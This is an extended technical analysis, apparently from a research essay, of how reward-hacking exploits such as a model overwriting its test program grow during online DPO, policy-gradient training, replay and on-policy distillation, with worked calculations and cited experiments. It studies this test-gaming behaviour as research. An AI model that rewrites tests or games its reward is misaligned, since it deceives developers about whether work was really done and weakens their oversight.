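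With fresh samples, behaviors that have become more likely also show up in the next batch. The check then rejects ordinary mistakes, but it accepts samples that overwrite the test.

### Fresh pairs and a moving reference

Online preference optimization draws new pairs from the latest model and may also replace the reference policy with that model. These two changes are easy to confuse.

If an exploit starts at 1% and wins 55% of its comparisons, with β = 0.1, random pairs and a frozen reference, the optimum is a 7.0% share. This is true for both fixed and fresh pairs, because fresh pairs only measure the same win rate again. But the speed differs, because a fraction 2p(1 − p) of fresh pairs contains exactly one exploit when the exploit share is p. That fraction rises from 2% at the start to 13% when the share reaches 7%, while for fixed pairs it stays at 2%. While exploits are rare, the push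 from fresh pairs is roughly proportional to the exploit share, as under a plain policy gradient, so growth compounds, though the frozen reference limits it.

Updating the reference removes that limit. The margin returns to zero at the start of each round, and the odds multiply by 7.4 again. The exploit's share is 7.0% after one round, 36% after two, and 81% after three. Three full rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by three. In principle, the share would grow this way even if developers reused the original pairs each time, because the same win rate would apply to a new starting point.

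Reporting only that a run used "iterative DPO" omits an important setting, because runs with the same win rate can end with very different exploit shares.

### An argument that fresh samples shouldn't matter

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why online training generally gives better results than training directly on fixed preference pairs. The usual online method first trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses it to score fresh samples during reinforcement learning. The fresh samples add no new human judgments, so everything the reward model has learned about people's preferences comes from the original pairs. The advantage of online training is therefore puzzling, because passing the data through a reward model can lose information but not create any.

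They prove that the two approaches coincide under ideal assumptions. The argument is easiest to follow without a reference policy:

- Every policy defines a reward, namely the sum of its log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. Offline training searches for the policy whose reward makes the observed preferences most likely.
- The online method searches for the reward model that makes the same preferences most likely. If the reward models can represent exactly the same rewards as the policies, the two searches have the same solutions.
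- Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which favors varied responses, then finds the policy that corresponds to the fitted reward. It is the policy that offline training would have found directly.

The proof assumes exact optimization. With a reference policy, it also assumes that the model can represent the best possible policies.

The result holds regardless of coverage, but it guarantees less when coverage is poor, because the set of optimal solutions shared by the two methods is then large. If no pair contains an exploit, a reward model that scores exploits very high can fit the data as well as one that scores them very low. Both belong to the set, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a particular run will find.

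The argument also does not apply when an outside check scores the fresh samples, because the check adds new information. In the arithmetic game, the test program labels responses that the original pairs never contained. Training on a fixed dataset without any exploits can't reward overwriting the test, but a fresh sample can overwrite it by chance and be preferred.

Fresh samples need a reward that distinguishes between them. Swamy and colleagues show this with a linear version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human demonstrations over its own samples. On average, its updates are identical to those of supervised fine-tuning, because it treats every sample from the model as equally bad. This pushes all the samples down alike, and the pushes cancel after normalization.

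### Simple rewards and complicated policies

A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests why the equivalence fails in practice. The researchers trained small open Pythia models to summarize text, using the DPO loss and the same settings for offline and online training. For the online runs, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original human preferences, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with ones written by people.

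The starting model with 1.4 billion parameters won 26.2% of comparisons. One epoch of offline DPO raised this to 49.7%, and two epochs raised it to 52.2%. Online DPO reached 56.1% from the starting model and 59.3% from the offline DPO model. At 2.8 billion parameters, offline DPO reached 54.9%, and online DPO from the same starting model reached 60.8%.

The advantage of these "online" runs comes from replacing the original pairs with the model's own samples and a reward model's labels. It can't come from compounding, because the runs sampled only once, before training, and did not refresh the pairs as the model changed.

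The researchers favor the explanation that there is a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing it. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from limited data, and the second stage searches only policies that are optimal for simple rules. Offline DPO has to find a good policy among many more candidates with the same amount of data.

Two further experiments support this. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one was about as simple as judging it, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference, so judging them well required knowing the hidden text. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354. The researchers also tested five other explanations and found that none was sufficient alone, though they say it is hard to rule them out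 conclusively.

This account suggests a reason to worry about exploits. "Prefer answers with lists" is a simpler rule than "prefer helpful answers", and a reward model can learn it from few examples. Optimizing against that reward model would produce policies that follow the simpler rule well, even where lists make answers less helpful.

### A trusted judge against a learned one

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA compared online and offline training, defining the true reward as the score from Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large reward model. Starting from fine-tuned Llama 3 models, they sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring response with a random one. In online runs, they drew four new responses per prompt during training.

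The table gives win rates over the starting model on new prompts from the same source. All these runs used four responses per prompt and a loss that accounts for how much better one response scored than another.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, labels from the true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online, scores from the true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, scores from a learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

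Online training did better than offline training when it had access to the true judge, but much worse when it used a reward model learned only from the preference data. In the runs with the learned reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell, so the model was increasingly exploiting errors in the learned reward.

This seems to conflict with the summarization experiments, where a learned reward model did better than offline DPO. The tasks and models differ, and so does the amount of optimization. One round of choosing among 25 samples can benefit from what a reward model has learned without selecting strongly for its errors, whereas repeated sampling keeps moving the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.

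Repeating the whole procedure with an updated reference improved both offline and online training. In the repeated offline runs, the researchers generated new pairs from the latest model for each round, so the data were fixed only within a round. The gap between the two approaches narrowed over successive rounds. With the true judge, the larger model won 85.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a separate set of prompts, after one online round and 93.8% after three. But because the researchers defined the judge's score as the truth, a response that exploits one of Nemotron's weaknesses would count as an improvement.

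In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine how a learned reward model goes wrong. Like Gao and colleagues, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, in this case for 30,000 examples. They then collected the responses a language model produced during reinforcement learning and checked each for tokens that were, in context, almost absent from the reward model's training data.

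When responses without such tokens were compared with the starting model's responses, the smaller model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time. For responses with such tokens, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above chance. These unfamiliar responses became more common as training continued, so on-policy training moved the model away from the kinds of responses that the preference data covered and toward ones where the reward was less reliable.

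Their remedy, BSPO, modifies PPO by giving unfamiliar tokens the lowest possible value. Across three sizes of reward model, the learned and gold rewards rose together under BSPO, while gold reward eventually fell under ordinary PPO. BSPO should help less against exploits already common in the reward model's data. For example, lists are familiar responses, so BSPO would not penalize them even if the reward model overrates them.

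### Lists and bold text

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring an exploit's share. It counts how often models use bold text and lists when a reward model favors these formats regardless of content. A list isn't always an exploit, since some answers are clearer as lists, but a rise in lists caused by a biased score is similar to one.

They began with about 71,600 preference pairs and removed the examples containing bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred response had the format. Adding 0.7% bold-text pairs raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%, measured on pairs of responses that were identical apart from the format. Adding 0.7% list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. A reward model trained with both kinds of pairs preferred bold 83% of the time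 and lists 80% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used this last reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in several ways. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three sets of 20,000, sampling new responses from the latest model and updating the reference model for each set. Both methods drew five responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst, so they used the same number of reward model queries.

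Iterative DPO produced more bold text and more lists than offline DPO. Its bias after the first 20,000 pairs was already about the same as offline DPO's after 60,000, and it kept rising in later rounds. The multiplier roughly predicts this, because more pairs from the same starting model mostly remeasure the same win rates, while a new round can multiply the odds again.

The effect was much smaller than the formula predicts. With β = 0.1, an 80% win rate would multiply the odds of a list by about a million, but lists stayed below 60% of responses in these runs. Lists probably won far fewer than 80% of their comparisons, because the real pairs also differed in content. Training may also have stopped far short of the optimum, since it made only two passes over the data at a low learning rate.

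The experiment introduced fresh samples and the updated reference together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A run with fresh pairs and a frozen reference would separate their effects. PPO also produced more bias than offline DPO, but that comparison is less informative because PPO's initial reference penalty was 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

### How fresh the pairs need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, varied the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the samples. Offline DPO never updates it, and fully online DPO updates it after every step. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with checkable answers and, separately, on chat prompts that a reward model scored. This table shows accuracy on the MATH-500 test and win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length:

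| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new samples every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable |
| DPO, new samples every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new samples every 5 steps | not reported | 78.7% |
| DPO, new samples every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On math, refreshing the samples every 100 steps worked about as well as refreshing them every step. The largest difference was between never refreshing them and refreshing them occasionally. If exploits follow the same pattern, making training slightly off-policy would do little to stop them from spreading. The experiment doesn't test this directly because it measures performance, not exploit shares.

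In the math runs, each pair consists of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. As with GRPO, a prompt whose responses all score the same contributes nothing to training. In Case B, the chosen response would therefore always be an exploit.

The chat runs did show one familiar form of reward hacking. The reward model gave higher scores to longer responses, and response length generally increased in both the online and semi-online runs. The researchers chose checkpoints by length-normalized reward, so the scores in the table come from models selected to limit this problem. On math, with a frozen reference and faster training, responses could instead suddenly become very short, and the reward on validation problems fell as well.

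## Stale samples, replay and on-policy training without a reward

Fresh samples and a task reward usually come together, so when an exploit takes over a run, it is hard to tell which was responsible. Some training methods have only one of the two, and others use slightly outdated samples. These intermediate cases suggest that an exploit's growth compounds whenever training favors it more strongly as it becomes more common. Fresh samples usually create this feedback, but reweighting old samples or penalizing old failures can too.

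### Policy gradients on a frozen batch

Suppose that developers sample a batch once from a model μ, score it, and then take many policy gradient steps on it. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this update:

average over samples y from μ of (r(y) − V) · ∇ log π(y)

If no weight r − V is negative, where V is the baseline, this is weighted supervised fine-tuning with a fixed target. An exploit that earns 1 and makes up a share p₀ of the batch moves toward a share of p₀(1 − V)/(s − V), where s is the batch's average reward. With V = 0, the target is p₀/s, the same as for one round of rejection sampling, which is 3.3% in Case A and 100% in Case B. With V = −1, failures have a weight of 1 and successes a weight of 2, so the targets are 1.5% in Case A and 2.0% in Case B.

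With fresh samples, the baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction. On a frozen batch it also changes where training ends, and negative weights make the result depend on how varied the honest solutions are. These are the exploit's final shares in Case A, calculated from the limit that Arnal and colleagues derive for softmax logits:

| Baseline V | If all honest solutions are identical | If there are 100 equally common honest solutions |
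|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 4.2% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 0.29 | 0% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the probability of a failed response raises the probability of the other responses in proportion to their current probability. As with the plain gradient on fresh samples, this favors the most common successful response, which is the exploit if honest solutions are varied enough. When V reaches the average reward, here 0.3, that single response ends up with all the probability.

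In Case B the exploit approaches 100% for every baseline from 0 up, and only the speed differs. The times below use the plain softmax gradient and the same units as the earlier calculations for policy gradients:

| Samples | Baseline | Time for the exploit to go from 1% to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Any | 108 |
| Frozen | 0 | 559 |
| Frozen | 0.01 (the average reward) | 464 |
| Frozen | 0.5 | 144 |

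With the average reward as the baseline, training on the frozen batch raises the exploit's log-odds at a constant rate. Training on fresh samples is 4.3 times faster, entirely because of feedback. If exploits start at 0.1%, it is 6.8 times faster.

The last row is more surprising because growth accelerates even though exploits remain 1% of the batch. The gradient of log π(y) is larger when y is less likely, so training pushes down harder on failures that the model has mostly stopped producing, and the exploit gains probability. So even accelerating growth in the log-odds doesn't prove that a run used fresh samples. Rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, as in the version of REINFORCE that Xiong and colleagues tested, are equivalent to V = 0.5 apart from a factor of two. The calculation treats all failures as one response, but in a real model some of the freed probability would go to failures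 that aren't in the batch.

Arnal and colleagues tested the theory on a simple problem with 100 choices and then on language models. In the simple problem, the final policy kept many choices when the baseline V was below the average reward of about 0.54, but only one as soon as V exceeded that average. They then trained Llama and Qwen models on math problems, drawing eight responses per prompt and updating the sampling model every 250 steps. All seven runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the baseline was each prompt's average reward. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable.

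*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains the benefit of a lower baseline by showing that the update is ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that imitates the older model's responses. That term covers exploits and failures alike, so it holds an exploit near its original share. The lower baseline doesn't help on every task, though. In one comparison using stale samples, from *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), it averaged 48.4% on seven math benchmarks against 46.4% for GRPO, but did worse on three sets of competition problems.

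A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can make the source of the samples irrelevant to the final result. Cao, Yuan and Xie prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) that at the penalized optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for every response that the reference can produce. If the baseline is the average of this quantity, every advantage is zero at that optimum, whichever model supplied the samples. With β = 0.5, the exploit in Case B therefore has the same resting point, 6.9%, on stale samples as on fresh ones. This requires a batch that contains exploits, and the paper's guarantee for finite data requires good coverage of all the policies that training might reach.

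### Importance weights

Without a penalty, Cao and colleagues show, the best policy is generally not a resting point of stale updates unless each sample has an importance weight. This is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it:

importance weight = π(y) / μ(y)

Averaging over old samples with these weights gives the same result as averaging over fresh ones. If an exploit has risen from 1% to 10% since the batch was sampled, each instance of it in the batch counts ten times, so together they have as much influence as the instances in a fresh batch would. With a large enough batch, the weights fully restore compounding, so the frozen run in Case B takes 108 units instead of 464.

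Reweighting a finite batch gives a poor estimate when exploits are rare. Suppose that 1,600 responses come from a model with an exploit share of 0.1%, and that the current model's share is 50%. Each exploit in the batch has a weight of 500. The exploits' weights should total 800, but the total can only be a multiple of 500, and there is a 20% chance that the batch contains no exploits. If the original share were 1%, the same size of batch would contain about 16 exploits with a weight of 50 each, which would give a much better estimate.

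Longer responses make the noise worse because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. Cao and colleagues write that the variance typically grows exponentially with length, which makes whole-response weights impractical for language models.

PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token instead. These ratios are much less noisy, but they restore only part of the feedback. If a single token decides whether a response is an exploit, and that token has become ten times as likely, it gets the full weight of 10. If ten tokens have each become 1.26 times as likely, the response is also about ten times as likely, but no token has a weight above 1.26. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* weights positive and negative examples differently and can be used on an entirely fixed dataset.

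### What clipping limits

PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio ρ between a token's current and old probability. For a token with advantage A, they maximize

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

If A is positive and ρ exceeds 1 + ε, the expression stops increasing, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With ε = 0.2, a common value, a token with a probability of 0.1% reaches the cap at 0.12%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) express this limit as a maximum increase of ε times the old probability.

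The cap applies separately to each batch, because the ratio returns to 1 when the current model generates new samples. If a single token decides whether the model exploits, and each batch multiplies that token's probability by the cap, the probability rises from 0.1% to 50% in 35 batches, or from 1% to 50% in 22. Raising the cap to 1.3 reduces these numbers to 24 and 15. Clipping therefore slows explosive growth to steady exponential growth, and has no effect on an exploit that was already growing more slowly than the cap allows.

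Even this limit isn't guaranteed. If developers take only one gradient step per batch, every ratio is 1 when they compute the gradient, so clipping does nothing. A large step can raise a token's ratio past the cap, and clipping doesn't bring it back down. Training on other tokens can raise it further because they share the same parameters. An exploit can also depend on several tokens, and if three of them each become 1.2 times as likely, the exploit becomes about 1.73 times as likely.

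Chen and colleagues report that clipping usually affects under 1% of tokens in GRPO training. It could still affect exploits often, because a rare token reaches the cap after a very small increase in probability.

Clipping also seems to matter more once developers use importance weights. When Xiong and colleagues added unclipped weights to repeated rejection sampling, the model did worse than it did without weights. They suspect that the few weights far from 1 were responsible.

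### Samples that lag by some updates

In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so each sample comes from a version of the model a few updates old. Arnal and colleagues note that computing a reward can take minutes or hours for code, web tasks or human feedback, and waiting for it would leave expensive hardware idle.

With stale samples, the push on an exploit depends on its share some updates ago, so the feedback loop still operates but with a delay. In Case B, with the average reward as the baseline and no importance weights, a lag of k updates delays the point where exploits reach a one-half share by about 3.2 times k updates from a starting share of 1%, and by about 5.5 times k from 0.1%. This approximation holds for both the natural and the plain gradient as long as the lag is short compared with the run. For example, starting from 1%,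 a lag of 4 updates adds about 13 updates to a run that would otherwise take 46. The same delay would be barely noticeable in a run that takes 1,000.

If developers refresh the sampling model only every 250 steps, the exploit's log-odds should rise in a straight line between refreshes and more steeply after each one. Researchers could look for these changes in slope by recording the exploit's share at every step, which would distinguish feedback from growth on a fixed batch. Semi-online DPO also refreshes its sampling model periodically, and its results on math tasks suggest that such delays may do little harm to performance.

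Long lags can also destabilize training. *ASymPO* (2026) studies asynchronous systems that don't record how likely each response was under the model that produced it. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so its positive and negative samples should have comparable influence. Without a shared reference, the current model's probabilities determine how much each side contributes to the loss, and one side can outweigh the other. In Case B with a frozen batch, for example, the log-probabilities of failures grow in magnitude as the failures become less likely, while their advantages stay the same.

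### Replaying rare successes

A replay buffer stores past responses so that training can reuse them. Developers may want to store successes on hard prompts because they take the most samples to find, but these successes are also the most likely to be exploits.

Suppose a model exploits a Case B prompt 0.01% of the time, or once per 10,000 responses on average. In ordinary on-policy training, that exploit affects one update or a few, and the model then has to produce another. If developers store the exploit and make it one sixteenth of every later batch, it constantly pushes the model toward exploiting, however rarely the model would produce it again. If successes have positive weights and failures have zero weight, exploits reach half of the model's responses to the prompt after 163 units of time. The plain policy gradient on fresh samples would need about 10,000.

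Replay turns one lucky sample into a fixed dataset, so the exploit can become more likely without the policy generating it again. Once the exploit appears regularly in fresh samples, both the replayed and the fresh samples reinforce it.

Importance weights could prevent this in principle. At the start, the stored exploit makes up 6.25% of the batch but only 0.01% of the model's responses, so its correct weight is 0.0016. A ratio that compares the current model only with the version that wrote the response starts at about 1, because it doesn't include how often the buffer repeats that response. Code that corrects for old samples but not for repeated ones can therefore amplify a single exploit considerably.

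The calculation assumes that the model learns a reusable pattern from the stored response instead of memorizing it for one prompt.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates the teacher's text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the student writes the responses and the teacher scores each token. A token's advantage is its log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the student. On average, this minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

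This training moves the student's exploit share toward the teacher's without using a test program. If the student exploits a prompt 1% of the time and the teacher 0.1%, the student's share falls toward 0.1%, even if every exploit would pass the test. With a teacher at 90%, the share rises toward 90%. In a plain gradient calculation with this second teacher, the student's share rises from 1% to one half in 20 units, compared with 108 with a task reward. A rare exploit still appears in few samples, so the update to its log-odds is again proportional to p(1 − p), but it is also proportional to the distance from the teacher's log-odds. Growth therefore compounds at first and stops at the teacher's share.

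Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" in the sense that a low value always means the teacher favors the behavior. If the teacher picked up an exploit during its own reinforcement learning, the student learns it as faithfully as anything else, and may learn it much faster than the teacher did. In one experiment, the lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning on math, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 gradient steps, while the original reinforcement learning took 70. The lab measured math scores and KL divergence, but did not test whether an exploit would transfer as quickly.

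Which tokens the teacher penalizes could also matter. In an example about ice cubes in a frying pan, a student treats the question as pure arithmetic and forgets that ice melts. The teacher penalizes the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it. The method also ignores how a token affects later ones. Similarly, a teacher might heavily penalize the token that starts a rewrite of test.py but barely penalize the rest of the rewrite. This is enough if the student reaches a clear decision point, but an exploit that develops through many harmless-looking steps would be harder to discourage.

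As with policy gradients, an exploit that never appears in the student's samples doesn't spread, even if the teacher uses it constantly. Training the student to imitate the teacher's own text could introduce it. Where the teacher has several reasonable continuations, reverse KL tends to make the student favor only some of them. Jin, Min and colleagues find in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that this reduces variety and makes the training signal unstable where the teacher is uncertain.

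Many systems now combine these signals. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or something close to it. LMSYS (2026) describes two modes in its training software Miles. One sets the task reward to zero, and the other adds it to the teacher's signal. In the second mode, the teacher acts like a reference policy. If the teacher produces the exploit in Case B 0.1% of the time and the two signals have equal weight, the exploit rate settles at 0.27%. If the teacher's signal has a tenth of the reward's weight, the rate settles at 96%.

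The teacher can also be an earlier version of the same model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data, which lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. The same procedure might reduce an exploit that appeared late in training, if developers still have a checkpoint from before the exploit spread.

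### Samples with no useful score

If developers train on a model's own samples with equal weights and no teacher, the average update is zero. A response becomes more likely only when it happens to appear in a batch more often than expected, and it may appear less often than expected in the next batch.

A model can still change when it is trained on its own samples without a reward. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses and found that its instruction following got worse at any practical learning rate. They suggest that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, and that once training has changed the model, the remaining samples are off-policy. The share of responses that use an exploit could drift in the same way, but nothing in this process would favor the exploit.

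Random rewards should also average out, but in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of the model's responses that reasoned through code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Reasoning through code is not an exploit, but if a habit can spread this far when the reward doesn't favor it, the spread of an exploit during reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that reward caused it.

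Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. When a rare token gets a positive advantage, it soon reaches the cap of 1.2 times its old probability. A token whose old probability was above 83% can never reach that cap, so clipping doesn't restrict it. Training could then favor behaviors that were already common, even though the rewards carry no information.

Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their random-reward runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the raw training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the raw signal is mostly noise that cancels over many updates, while a small consistent bias accumulates. However, they did find that clipping made the model's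 responses less varied.

Their explanation is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident. This helps explain why strong models degrade less and have smoother training curves. It doesn't explain an improvement, since in the same analysis random rewards cancel the entire average signal favoring correct answers.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers. Chen and colleagues object that a distilled Llama model also improved, while a smaller, possibly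 contaminated Qwen model didn't. They acknowledge, however, that the Llama model's base and teacher were contaminated too.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that models trained this way should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

An experiment by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, is particularly relevant because it removes fresh sampling altogether. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. Both learned from identical frozen responses with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates:

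| Source of the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

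The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so leaked test questions can't explain all of the gains. A feedback loop can't explain all of them either, because the responses never changed. The model being trained differed within each pair, and the later checkpoint moved much further. The large gap between the average and best runs suggests that chance also had a large influence.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They argue that training can draw out abilities the model already has if the prompt calls for them, even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right.

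The dispute remains open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping. It is a good reason for research on exploits to include a control run with random rewards. If the exploit's share rises as much in that run as under the real reward, the cause is probably in the model or the optimizer, and closing the loophole in the test may not stop the rise.

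## How fast rare exploits grow in measured reinforcement learning runs

The growth equations for policy gradients predict how much longer a rarer exploit takes to spread, but each has a different exponent. Finding out which is most accurate requires training runs where the exploit's initial share is known and exploits are counted at every step. In runs that meet these conditions, rarer exploits usually took longer to spread, but the training recipe often mattered as much as initial rarity, and in some runs the exploit never became dominant.

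### One rewarded word at a time

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs with a planted exploit that a program can count exactly. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training, trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps of 128 responses each. The reward combined a visible score for the task in the prompt with a hidden score, which was 1 if the response contained a particular word and 0 otherwise:

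reward = (1 − h) × visible score + h × hidden score

The weight h is the amount a response gains by including the word. Neither the word nor the hidden score appeared in the prompt, so the model could find this exploit only by chance.

In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The last three columns of this table are calculated, not measured. They solve the three growth equations for Case B, with each equation scaled to give the measured 11 steps for "forgotten":

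| Rewarded word | Initial share | Measured steps to one half | Natural gradient | Plain gradient divided by the standard deviation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and still rising.

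The plain gradient predicts times that are far too long for every word. The natural gradient fits "midnight" but predicts much too fast a spread for the three rarest words. The version divided by the standard deviation is the closest overall, although its predictions are too slow for "midnight" and "copper" and slightly too fast for "Tuesday".

This fit doesn't show that the runs normalized their advantages. Prime Intellect describes comparing each response with its group's average but doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, we would expect the plain gradient's prediction to fit best, but it fits worst. The optimizer could explain the difference, because common optimizers such as Adam divide each parameter's gradient by its recent size, which partly makes up for the weak signal from a rare word.

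The initial shares are also very uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, only one of which contained "Tuesday". One story in 640 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the three rarest words could have started at the same share. If the true share for "Tuesday" were 0.12% instead of the measured 0.16%, the normalized equation would predict about 100 steps. Each word also seems to have had only one run, so chance could account for some of the differences.

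In Prime Intellect's slightly different reading, each doubling of the initial share above 1% saves about 3 to 5 steps, while below 1% the relationship flattens because the early search for the word takes up most of the time. The relationship is flat between "ocean" and "copper", but halving the share again, from "copper" to "Tuesday", adds more than 55 steps.

Waiting for the first example can't explain much of that delay either. When 0.16% of stories contain "Tuesday", a batch of 128 has an 18% chance of including one, so the word should take five or six steps to appear on average. Most of the delay must come after that, while the word is still too rare to be reinforced much.

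"Tuesday" may also be harder to add to a forest story than the other words. Training on it changed other words in the stories. "Iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Training on "copper" had almost no side effects, since a copper key fits easily into a fairy tale. The growth equations treat the exploit as a single choice with one logit, which describes "copper" better than it describes "Tuesday".

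### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" and that rare exploits only grow slowly. The growth equations support this in principle, because any share above zero grows when only the exploit earns reward. The experiment supports it for shares down to about 0.16%, for a single word, in a model with 1 billion parameters.

A run of 100 steps with 128 responses per step produces 12,800 responses. An exploit needs an initial share of about 0.023% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once among them. At an initial share of one in a million, the chance is 1.3%, so the exploit would almost certainly receive no reinforcement. The practical minimum initial share is therefore roughly one divided by the number of responses in the run. An exploit that starts below this minimum can still rise above it without being sampled if training on other behaviors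 makes it more likely.

Most exploits are also more complicated than adding a word. Overwriting a test takes several lines of working code, and a partial attempt usually earns no reward. In the forest stories, the model could get the full hidden reward by adding the rewarded word anywhere.

### The effect of task difficulty

In most of the other experiments, the prompts asked for short texts that met a list of conditions, such as exactly five sentences, all in lowercase, without commas. The hidden word was "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompts the same and changed only how the visible score was calculated:

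| How the visible score works | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | stays near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

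"Silver" spread fastest when the visible score was stuck near zero and slowest when it could improve gradually. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two rewards competing, since only the hidden reward distinguishes responses that all have the same visible score.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation produces this competition, but subtracting the group average alone does not. If including "silver" has no effect on the visible score, the word raises a response's expected reward by h, however much the visible scores vary. Suppose that h is 0.1 and one response in a group of 16 contains the word. After the division, that response has an advantage of 3.87 if all the visible scores are equal, but its expected advantage falls to about 1 if they vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. An optimizer that rescales the whole gradient could have a similar effect, so the difficulty results are indirect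 evidence that something in these runs rescaled the training signal.

A stricter task can make the exploit spread faster, even when the task forbids the exploit. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", including "silver", but the model used "silver" more. The rule excluded so many ordinary words that the visible score soon stopped improving.

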